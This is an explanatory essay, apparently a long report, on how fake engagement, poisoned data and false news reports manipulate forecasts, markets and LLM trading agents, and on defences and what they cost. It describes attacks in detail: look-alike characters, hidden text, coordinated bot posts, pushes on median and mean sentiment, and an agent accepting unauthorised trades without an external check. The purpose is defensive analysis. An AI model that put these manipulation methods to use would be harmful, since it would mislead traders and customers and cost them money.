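With ten more fake reservations, a brief attack has a permanent effect. In the long run, all 400 toys go to real customers. Deleting the fake reservations from the record would change nothing, because the window display now sustains the demand. To undo the attack, somebody would have to take Robin out of the window or push the forecast below 300.

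Companies can also destabilise one another's forecasts. Suppose two shops promote Robin, and each toy in either shop's forecast adds 0.6 to demand at both. A shop affected only by its own forecast would be stable at ε = 0.6, but if both shops raise their forecasts together, the combined effect is 1.2 and the errors grow. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that forecasters who predict the same outcome can produce mathematical chaos if they adjust their models too quickly. They also find conditions under which all the forecasters' models stabilise if adjusted cautiously.

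### Attackers who respond to the model

Perdomo and colleagues also consider people who change their own data to get a better result from a model. In their simulation, loan applicants alter details such as the number of their credit lines to lower their predicted risk of default. The cost of an alteration of size d is:

cost = d²/(2ε)

If faking a given change costs half as much, ε doubles. This suggests a further danger of cheap fake engagement. Besides letting people add more of it, the low price makes them respond more strongly to each new version of the model, which could push ε past γ/β.

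As long as ε stays below that limit, retraining converges despite the manipulation. But the resulting model is the best one for manipulated data, so the applicants or the toys may not deserve their scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, compares the process to adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly train a model on inputs designed to fool its current version.

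Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, add an attacker who can replace a fixed share of the training data with anything. Their learner is a system, such as a recommender, whose choices gradually change what users want. They mention fake accounts on recommenders as one reason to study the problem. Before each update, the learner estimates the direction of improvement using an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

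The paper proves that repeated retraining on partly corrupted data ends up close to a stable policy, provided there is enough honest data about every situation the system might meet. A new product with twenty genuine ratings may not meet that condition. The guaranteed limit on the error grows with the square root of the corrupted share, so reducing the fakes from 4% of the data to 1% would only halve it. The other evidence comes from simulations.

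*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also separates occasional from persistent attackers, for models that learn one task after another. It calls an attack frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total. With its defence, learning still converges if the fraction of poisoned tasks keeps shrinking. In the shop, the 20 reservations made once meet that condition because they poison only one retraining, whereas the 10 made before every retraining poison them all.

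### One upvote and an upside-down chart

Real people don't respond linearly, so experiments are needed to see whether false popularity fades. In the two best-known experiments, a visible score or chart took the place of the forecast.

For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor worked with a news site similar to Reddit, which they could not name. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive one false upvote, one false downvote or neither. According to MIT News, a false upvote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to upvote it too, which would raise a 5% chance to 6.6%. Comments given a false upvote ended up with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to get a very high rating.

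The false downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes but also prompted other users to correct them with upvotes, and the two responses cancelled out in the final ratings, according to Taylor (2013) in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. He and his colleagues also found little evidence that a false vote attracted a different kind of voter. The same groups of users voted more favourably, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

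False upvotes attracted more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who was not involved in the study, wondered whether upvotes and downvotes had different effects because the mood on this site was generally positive. Users of a site where people enjoy criticising might correct false praise instead.

The experiment tested comments, but a vote on a post can also determine who sees it. To study this, Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger voted at random on a new Reddit post every two minutes for five months. They concluded that sites like Reddit need countermeasures against people who try to influence what others read, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*.

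For an earlier paper, *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, Watts, Matthew Salganik and Peter Dodds let 14,341 people download unknown songs, either with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly, but quality did not determine a song's exact rank.

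In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted a real song chart and showed it to new participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs recovered over time, and the inverted chart as a whole did not become self-fulfilling. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall. A seller who promotes a poor product this way may therefore shrink the market, perhaps because customers try the apparent favourite, dislike it and leave.

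In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Arnout van de Rijt suggests how a better option can recover after falling behind. Most people may follow the crowd, but if enough people choose what they think is best, their choices give others a reason to do the same. The better option gains ground with each group of newcomers and can eventually take the lead.

This recovery can be very slow on a site that displays running totals. Suppose Robin and a rival toy have 100 likes each, and someone buys Robin 50 more, which gives it 60% of the total. If each later user picks a toy with a probability equal to its current share, Robin's expected share stays at 60% for ever. Now suppose that only half of the users follow the crowd and the rest like the two toys equally. Robin's extra 10 percentage points shrink according to:

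remaining advantage ≈ 10 × (250/N)^(1 − s)

If half of users follow the crowd, the advantage falls to 5 points when the total reaches 1,000 likes, and to 2.5 points at 4,000. If 90% follow the crowd, halving the advantage takes about 256,000 likes.

The shop's forecast recovered much faster because each retraining used only the latest week's data. Hardt finds the same contrast in language models trained partly on their own output. If the developer replaces the old data each round with a new set containing a fixed share of real text, the early errors shrink by a constant factor each round. If the developer keeps all the old data, the errors shrink much more slowly, at a rate that depends on the share of real text in the newly added data.

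### Why prices reverse more easily than popularity

Share prices recovered within minutes of the false Associated Press report, once the correction removed the reason to sell. Traders can also reverse a price change without any correction, because they can profit from doing so. That profit is easy to calculate in a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a large experiment on Manifold, a betting site with about 10,000 active users at the time. Each "yes" share pays 1 if the event happens, and each "no" share pays 1 if it doesn't. The site's software holds a reserve of both and sets the price as follows:

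price of a yes share = no shares in reserve / all shares in reserve

Every trade must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged. With 100 shares of each kind, the price is 0.50, corresponding to a 50% chance. To push it to 0.55, a manipulator must pay 10.55 for 20.10 yes shares. If the true chance is 50%, those shares are worth 10.05 on average, an expected loss of 0.50. Another trader can then buy 20.10 no shares for 9.55, which returns the price to 0.50 and brings an expected gain of 0.50 at the manipulator's expense.

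In 817 prediction markets, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly raised prices by five percentage points, lowered them by five points, or left them alone. Prices moved partly back, fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A second experiment had broadly similar results in markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars.

One explanation is that the reward for correcting a price shrinks faster than the error. In the example above, undoing a push of one point would earn only 0.02, a twenty-fifth of the reward for undoing a push of five points. Traders may also take a rise in the price as a sign that somebody knows more than they do. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes worked because they were small enough to leave the prices plausible.

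The effect was weaker in markets with more traders and more activity, and where another betting site offered a price for the same event. In a racetrack experiment published in 1998, Colin Camerer placed large bets and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seems to have disappeared within about 20 minutes. Racing bettors see many similar races and probably agree more closely about what the odds should be.

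People have much less incentive to correct false popularity than to correct a mispriced bet or share. Someone who thinks a song has too many likes can't sell those likes at a profit, and usually can't remove them either. A bet is eventually settled, and a share's price can be compared with the company's accounts and dividends. But a song has no correct number of listeners apart from the number it attracts, so once false popularity has brought in real listeners, the chart no longer misstates the song's popularity.

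The contrast weakens when traders can't easily bet against a price, for example because they can't borrow shares in a small company to sell them short. Programs that buy because a price is rising also push it higher, at least for a while. And a false price can have effects that last after it falls. Galena Biopharma sold new shares at inflated prices before its share price dropped.

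## Defences and what they cost

Traders correct some of the price distortions that false posts cause, but only after others have traded at the wrong prices. Firms and platforms can act earlier, at any stage between the post and the order. The main drawback is that defences against false posts also block, delay or reduce the weight given to some true ones.

### Cleaning the text

Look-alike letters are the easiest trick to defeat. *Data interference* (2025) notes that they are widespread on social media, so their presence alone isn't a sign of an attack. Unicode, the standard that gives each character its computer code, has procedures for merging different encodings of one character, but these don't merge a Latin A with a Cyrillic one because Unicode counts them as different letters. The AI-text detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) therefore uses its own table to replace Cyrillic, Greek and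 stylised letters with Latin ones. It also deletes invisible characters. This cleaning adds almost no processing time.

Applying the table to new text helped the detector. Cleaning the training data as well hurt it, because this removed the manipulated examples it was supposed to learn from. This may matter less for a trading firm whose sentiment model is trained on ordinary news, which contains few such examples.

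A firm that also reads Russian posts can't simply convert every Cyrillic letter to its Latin lookalike. It could convert only words that mix the two alphabets, but that would miss a name like "TEXACO", which an attacker could write entirely in Cyrillic letters. To remove hidden phrases, the firm has to keep only the text that a browser would display, which takes longer than copying the page's code. Neither step stops a false report written in plain words.

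### Recognising bots

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested how well software can recognise posts written by language models. They had two models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users from their earlier messages, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. They measured the detectors' performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

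The best detector reached 0.97 on single posts of this kind, but none exceeded 0.72 on single posts by real Twitter bots. Averaging the scores of all an account's posts raised the best result on the real bots to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. A share promoter's account may post only once or twice, so 0.72 is the more relevant figure.

The real bots were also easy to detect. Researchers had found them through posts that revealed they were bots, and they predate today's language models. In the tests with imitations, the larger of the two models was harder to detect. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against using their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

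An attacker can easily reword a post but can't change the date an account was opened. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) therefore ignored the text and used details such as account age, followers and profile completeness. On 2,432 old Twitter accounts, this gave an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for a detector that used text. Combining the two raised the AUC only to 0.981. When he altered the bots' posts to contain as many links, hashtags and mentions as human ones, the text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The account-history detector's AUC didn't change because it doesn't use the posts.

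Nearly half of the human accounts in this collection had a verification badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so the detector may partly have learned to separate well-known people from newcomers. A shopper who joined last month to complain about an empty shelf would look more like a bot than most of these humans did, while aged or stolen accounts would look human.

Bots made up 43% of the collection, which also makes the result look better than it is. The detector found 89% of them and wrongly flagged about 5% of the humans, a rate calculated from the published figures. Among 10,000 accounts, 500 of them bots, a detector with the same rates would flag about 445 bots and 480 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be genuine.

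*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) criticises standard tests for comparing bots with randomly chosen users. It recommends comparing bots with people who post just as often, and testing detectors on later events and other platforms. It also warns that a detector trained on its own past decisions may learn to repeat its mistakes and suppress legitimate minority voices.

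### Finding groups

Other detectors look for accounts that act together. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected over a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They then added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, with messages written by a language model. Because they knew which channels were fake, they could measure what each detector missed.

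A search for identical text found every copied campaign but did no better than guessing once the model reworded each post. A search for simultaneous posting worked when the channels posted within five minutes of each other but failed when they spread their posts over six hours. Comparing the meaning of posts worked best. This method separated fake from genuine almost perfectly when each fake channel posted its message four times a day, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

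The detector did much worse against channels that posted the message once a day, each in its own style. To catch eight out of ten of them, it also had to flag 16.6% of the genuine channels, or about 32 if all 195 were active. Four out of five flagged channels would then be genuine. It wrongly flagged 30% of alternative-geopolitics channels but no Israeli ones. Another detector, which compared words instead of meanings, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels in a busy fortnight.

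Accounts that copy financial headlines resemble one another, as do channels that relay the same news agencies, so a detector set to catch quiet campaigns would probably flag many of these accounts. But a share promoter has less freedom to be quiet than a political campaigner, because moving an average of the last 30 minutes requires many posts in that time.

Calculating how much similarity would arise by chance can reduce such errors. The method in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) shuffles the record of which accounts shared which items and compares the real overlap between two accounts with their overlap in the shuffled versions. Two accounts then stand out if they share the same five obscure links, but not if all they share is one hugely popular post.

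Combining different kinds of behaviour also helps detect weaker coordination. According to *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026), using M kinds lowers the weakest detectable signal by a factor of √M. With four kinds, such as wording, links, hashtags and timing, a detector could find a group whose signal was half as strong, presumably as long as each kind adds separate evidence.

### Filters that read only the text

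A false report from one ordinary account would pass all these checks. Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can then judge a well-made report by its wording. A false report of a chief executive's arrest and a true one can have the same vocabulary, structure and kind of source. They differ only in whether the arrest happened, and the text doesn't contain that fact. The argument can be written as an inequality:

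share of false reports blocked − share of true reports blocked ≤ d

Here d measures how much the text of false reports differs from that of true ones, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If d is 0.1, a filter that blocks 2% of true reports can block at most 12% of false ones.

Careless fakes are easy to distinguish from genuine articles. Lu and Zhang filtered news articles by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Their fake articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine ones, and a threshold that wrongly removed 5% of genuine articles removed every fake. But when they made the fakes less predictable, the filter caught only 31% of them, and the remaining fakes still moved 67% of the forecasts that could have crossed the 50% line.

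Wang and Saxena's evidence that d is small is indirect. Their agent ignored a false arrest report without a source or a sign of urgency, and real breaking news also has a source and urgency. But they did not measure how much true and false reports overlap.

Their argument also applies only to filters that judge one item without checking it against anything else. A filter that can't determine whether an arrest happened can still detect that a post reports one and send the post to a slower check.

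### Comparing defences at equal false-positive rates

A filter that blocks everything stops every attack, so a low attack success rate means little without the false-positive rate. Most filters give each item a score and block those beyond a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the attack success rate but raises the false-positive rate. The table shows attack success rates for two hypothetical filters.

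| Genuine news blocked | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 35% |
| 5% | 38% | 24% |
| 15% | 20% | 12% |

Suppose A's developers report only their result at a 15% false-positive rate, and B's developers report only theirs at 2%. A appears better, with 20% against 35%, even though B is better at any equal false-positive rate. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend publishing the whole curve.

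A fair test of a filter also has to include true reports of the same kind as the false ones. Suppose one genuine headline in a thousand reports an arrest, a resignation or some other shock. A filter that blocks all of these headlines, and no other genuine ones, has a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, yet it hides the events that the owner may have bought the agent to handle.

Wang and Saxena's benchmark for text filters is too lenient. They report a 9.5% attack success rate and almost no false positives for their best design, in which several analysts feed an aggregator, but they measured false positives without any real shocks in the news. They write that a text filter would materially improve on this design if it halved the attack success rate while blocking no more than 5% of real news. Half of the undefended rate is about 31%, so by their own figures such a filter would do worse on both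 measures.

### Checking who issued a claim

A digital signature is a code that an issuer computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and changing one word of the message makes the check fail. A screenshot of an invented Trump post would have no valid signature.

Wang and Saxena suggest that agents should act only on claims that the issuer has signed, such as a company's filing with the SEC. They concede that the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist yet, and add that "a signature binds origin, not truth". The energy secretary's post about the tanker, for example, would have had a valid signature.

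Signatures protect against account hijacking only if the hijacker cannot use the signing key. If the platform signed whatever an account posted, the people who took over the SEC's account would have obtained a valid signature for their bitcoin announcement. If the agency kept the key on a separate device, control of a phone number would not have been enough to sign the announcement. However, the agency would then need the device for every post, which would be inconvenient on busy days.

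A list of approved publishers has fewer drawbacks but gives weaker protection. Lu and Zhang limited their forecasting program to the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in its archive. Without the list, five false articles from obscure websites moved 74% of the forecasts that could have crossed the 50% line. With it, they moved 14%, about as many as random variation would. The list did not make ordinary forecasts less accurate. But the archive took each publisher's name from the article's own data, and when the researchers relabelled the false articles with approved names, the figure rose to 77%.

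Provenance checks work much better for announcements by companies and governments than for estimates of demand, because much useful information has no official issuer. A shopper who photographs an empty shelf can't prove that a toy has sold out, but retailers read social media to hear from such people.

### Limits on each account and group

After scoring posts, a program can limit how much any one of them counts. In an earlier example, five posts about Halden Toys, each with 60 bought shares, counted as much as 75 ordinary posts. If no post could count for more than five times the average, the attacker would need 15 such posts to have the same effect. A post from a hijacked account with 37,500 followers would count as five ordinary posts instead of 75, but the limit would reduce the weight of a true announcement from that account just as much.

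Counting each account only once forces the attacker to use 75 accounts, which still cost less than a euro. Limiting how much a group of posts can count is a stronger defence. If software recognised the 75 posts as one group and counted them as ten posts, the mean score would fall only from +0.10 to about +0.05, and the attacker would need eight apparently unrelated groups to trigger the sale. However, the software might also mistake a hundred shoppers who independently report empty shelves for a group.

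### Why a median may not help

A median, the middle value when all scores are in order, is a common defence against extreme values. Suppose again that 200 genuine posts about Halden have a mean of +0.10 and the program sells at -0.20. Of these posts, 70 already score below -0.20. If b of n genuine posts are below the threshold, m fake ones pull the median below it when:

b + m > (n + m)/2, or m > n − 2b

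For Halden this is 200 − 140 = 60, so 61 fakes are enough. Moving the mean takes 75.

The median gives no protection here because scores can't go below -1. A single extreme value can distort a mean, but this limit already caps how far each fake post can pull it, however harsh the wording. Whether the median crosses the threshold depends only on how many scores lie on each side. The seventy critical customers already count towards the majority the attacker needs, which reduces the number of fake posts required.

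The median also lets the attacker use milder posts. Sixty-one fakes with a score of -0.30 would work as well as 61 with a score of -1. Moving the mean with posts that mild would take 600 of them, because each is only 0.10 below the threshold.

Which average is safer depends on the genuine posts. The table keeps their mean at +0.10.

| Genuine posts below the threshold, out of 200 | Fakes needed to move the mean | Fakes needed to move the median |
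|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75 | 121 |
| 62 | 75 | 77 |
| 70 | 75 | 61 |
| 90 | 75 | 21 |

The median is weakest when opinion is split, as it often is about a controversial company. Medians are more useful for counts, because a count has no upper limit. In the retailer's seven ordinary weeks, mentions of Robin averaged 500 a week. An eighth week with 2,500 mentions, most of them fake, would raise the mean to 750 but the median only to 550.

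Lu and Zhang found the same weakness in a method that takes the median of several forecasts. Their program made one forecast from each article, plus one without any news, and used the median. A single false article moved 18% of the forecasts that could have crossed the 50% line, compared with 56% when the program read all the articles together. Five false articles still moved 52%, because they produced five of the roughly seven forecasts used for the median. The method takes more computing time, but it made forecasts more accurate when there was no attack.

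### Independent confirmation and delay

A program can wait for another source to confirm a claim before it acts. Suppose two news outlets each publish one false story in a hundred. If they work independently, both will publish the same false story at most once in 10,000. If the second outlet copies half of what the first one publishes, both will be wrong once in 200. Wang and Saxena stress that the independence of the sources matters more than their number, since one attacker can post the same claim through several channels.

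Separate agents provide independence only if some of them have clean information, as some did in Sua and colleagues' tests. Lu and Zhang suggest that a program should lower its confidence when its sources disagree, instead of committing to the middle view.

Waiting also gives people time to correct a false report. Corrections came about two minutes after the false Associated Press report, 15 after the false SEC post and 22 after the tariff headline, so a five-minute delay would have been enough only in the first case.

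How much a firm loses by waiting depends on its business. Wang and Saxena estimate that news loses its trading value within seconds to minutes, so a 22-minute delay would defeat a fast trader's strategy. An investor who holds shares for years, or a retailer whose orders take days to arrive, loses almost nothing by waiting a day. Such firms could adopt a delay now without new technology.

### Human approval

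A person can hesitate, look for a second source or be away from the screen, and Wang and Saxena point out that delegating trades to an agent removes these obstacles to manipulation. But requiring a person to approve trades adds protection only if that person knows something the program doesn't, as did the trader who telephoned a client near the White House in 2013. Someone who sees the agent's summary of a false report and an "approve" button has no such extra information.

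The owner's attention is also limited. If an agent proposes ten trades a day and one in a thousand rests on a false report, the owner will see one bad proposal about every hundred days. By then, approving has probably become a habit. If the agent asked only about trades that are unusually large or depend on a single unconfirmed claim, the owner would have few enough questions to take each one seriously.

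### Smaller trades on unverified claims

A position limit can reduce the damage from a false report even when the agent doesn't know the report is false. Wang and Saxena propose that an agent should need stronger evidence for larger trades. If their agent could use only 10% of its $20,000 for trades based on unverified claims, its usual order on a false report would shrink from $16,000 to $2,000. A 10% price reversal would then cost the owner $200 instead of $1,600.

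The owner would also earn only an eighth as much when an unverified report was true, but a careful owner may gladly accept that in exchange for smaller losses when a report is false. The limit must apply to the combined holdings based on unverified claims, because otherwise ten false reports on ten days could build up the full position.

The limit should also depend on evidence from outside the report, such as a signed filing or confirmation from a separate feed, because that is harder to forge than a confident tone. If the agent itself estimates how reliable each claim is, a fake can raise the limit by being well written.

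Attack success rates do not reflect the value of a position limit. In 95% of Wang and Saxena's successful attacks, the agent changed its action, for example from waiting to buying, and not just the number of shares. A position limit would leave most of those changes in place but reduce the money lost, so a study of it should report losses as well as changed decisions. Wang and Saxena expect firms to adopt such limits early, but they did not test one.

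Software outside the language model should enforce the limit. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with a separate layer that checks the customer's permissions before releasing any trade. An agent without this protection accepted all 36 unauthorised trades in the test, and one with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20. The separate layer accepted none of them and allowed all eight valid trades. Eight is a small sample, though, and a system that wrongly blocked 30% of valid trades would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all eight.

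Such a layer checks whether an action is permitted but does not check the evidence behind it. If the owner allows the agent to buy Halden shares and a false report leads it to do so, the purchase is still authorised.

### Tracing the damage

To find every trade that a false report in an agent's memory has affected, a firm needs a record of what the agent read, what it stored and which orders followed. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

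A reviewer could rerun a decision with and without the suspect post. Running each version once is enough only if the agent always gives the same answer to the same input. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, leading models did so between 50% and 96% of the time, so the reviewer would have to repeat each version many times. Finding the mistake in a team of agents is harder still. On one test of failed runs, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

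### Order checks and trading halts

Brokers and exchanges see orders from many firms, but they don't see why anyone placed them. Ren and colleagues note that EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms, check orders before sending them and monitor trading as it happens. In the United States, brokers must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like typing errors. These checks can stop a program that tries to buy a million shares by mistake, but a $16,000 order passes easily, even if 10,000 customers each place one.

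US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, unless the session is nearly over. The false Associated Press report moved the index by about 1%, too little to trigger a halt. No equivalent rule halts trading when the index rises, and bitcoin exchanges have no shared rule for halting trading.

Individual shares have their own price limits, which for a large company are usually 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. Trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds. Because the average moves with the price, a steady climb of 6% in ten minutes would stay only about 2% above the average and cause no pause. For a share that costs $2, like Halden's, the limit is 20%, so a campaign that lifted the price by 8% would not reach it.

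A trading halt gives people time to check the news, but it applies whether the news is true or false and prevents owners from selling when they may most want to. Like a stricter filter, tighter limits would catch more false reports but also interrupt more genuine price changes, and they would do so for everyone at once.

### Labels and account removal

Platforms can label a doubtful post or remove the account behind it. Removal can take weeks. That may still be soon enough to keep some fakes out of training data, but it is too late for a program that bought shares within a second of the post. A label also comes too late for such a program, and it only helps if the software receives it. If a data feed delivers the text of a post but not later labels or deletion notices, the program will keep counting the post, much as Twitter's trends list kept showing topics after the attackers had deleted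 their posts.

A trading firm could ask its supplier for notices of removals and recalculate its scores each time. This is cheap and would at least shorten the effect of a campaign. But it would also let an attacker who can get honest accounts suspended remove those accounts' opinions from the average.

### What would have helped in April 2025

Most of these defences would have failed against the false headline about a 90-day tariff pause. It contained no odd characters, and nobody has shown that bots spread it. Taking a median would not have helped once most posts repeated the claim. A program that waited for two established news organisations to report it would have had both within minutes, because Reuters repeated CNBC's report. Human approval might not have helped, since professional traders were cheering.

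A program could have checked the headline against a transcript of Kevin Hassett's Fox News interview and found no such statement. A simpler rule, to buy only on an announcement from the White House or the president's own account, would have kept the program from buying that morning but still let it buy two days later, when Trump announced a real pause on Truth Social.

That rule would be expensive on other days, because officials often reveal policy in interviews before any written announcement. A limit on unverified trades would have been a reasonable compromise, since it needs no judgement about Hassett and would have made the mistake smaller. But anyone who bought at 10:09 and sold at the peak profited from the false story, and a trader who expects to be that fast has little reason to adopt a defence that would have prevented that trade.
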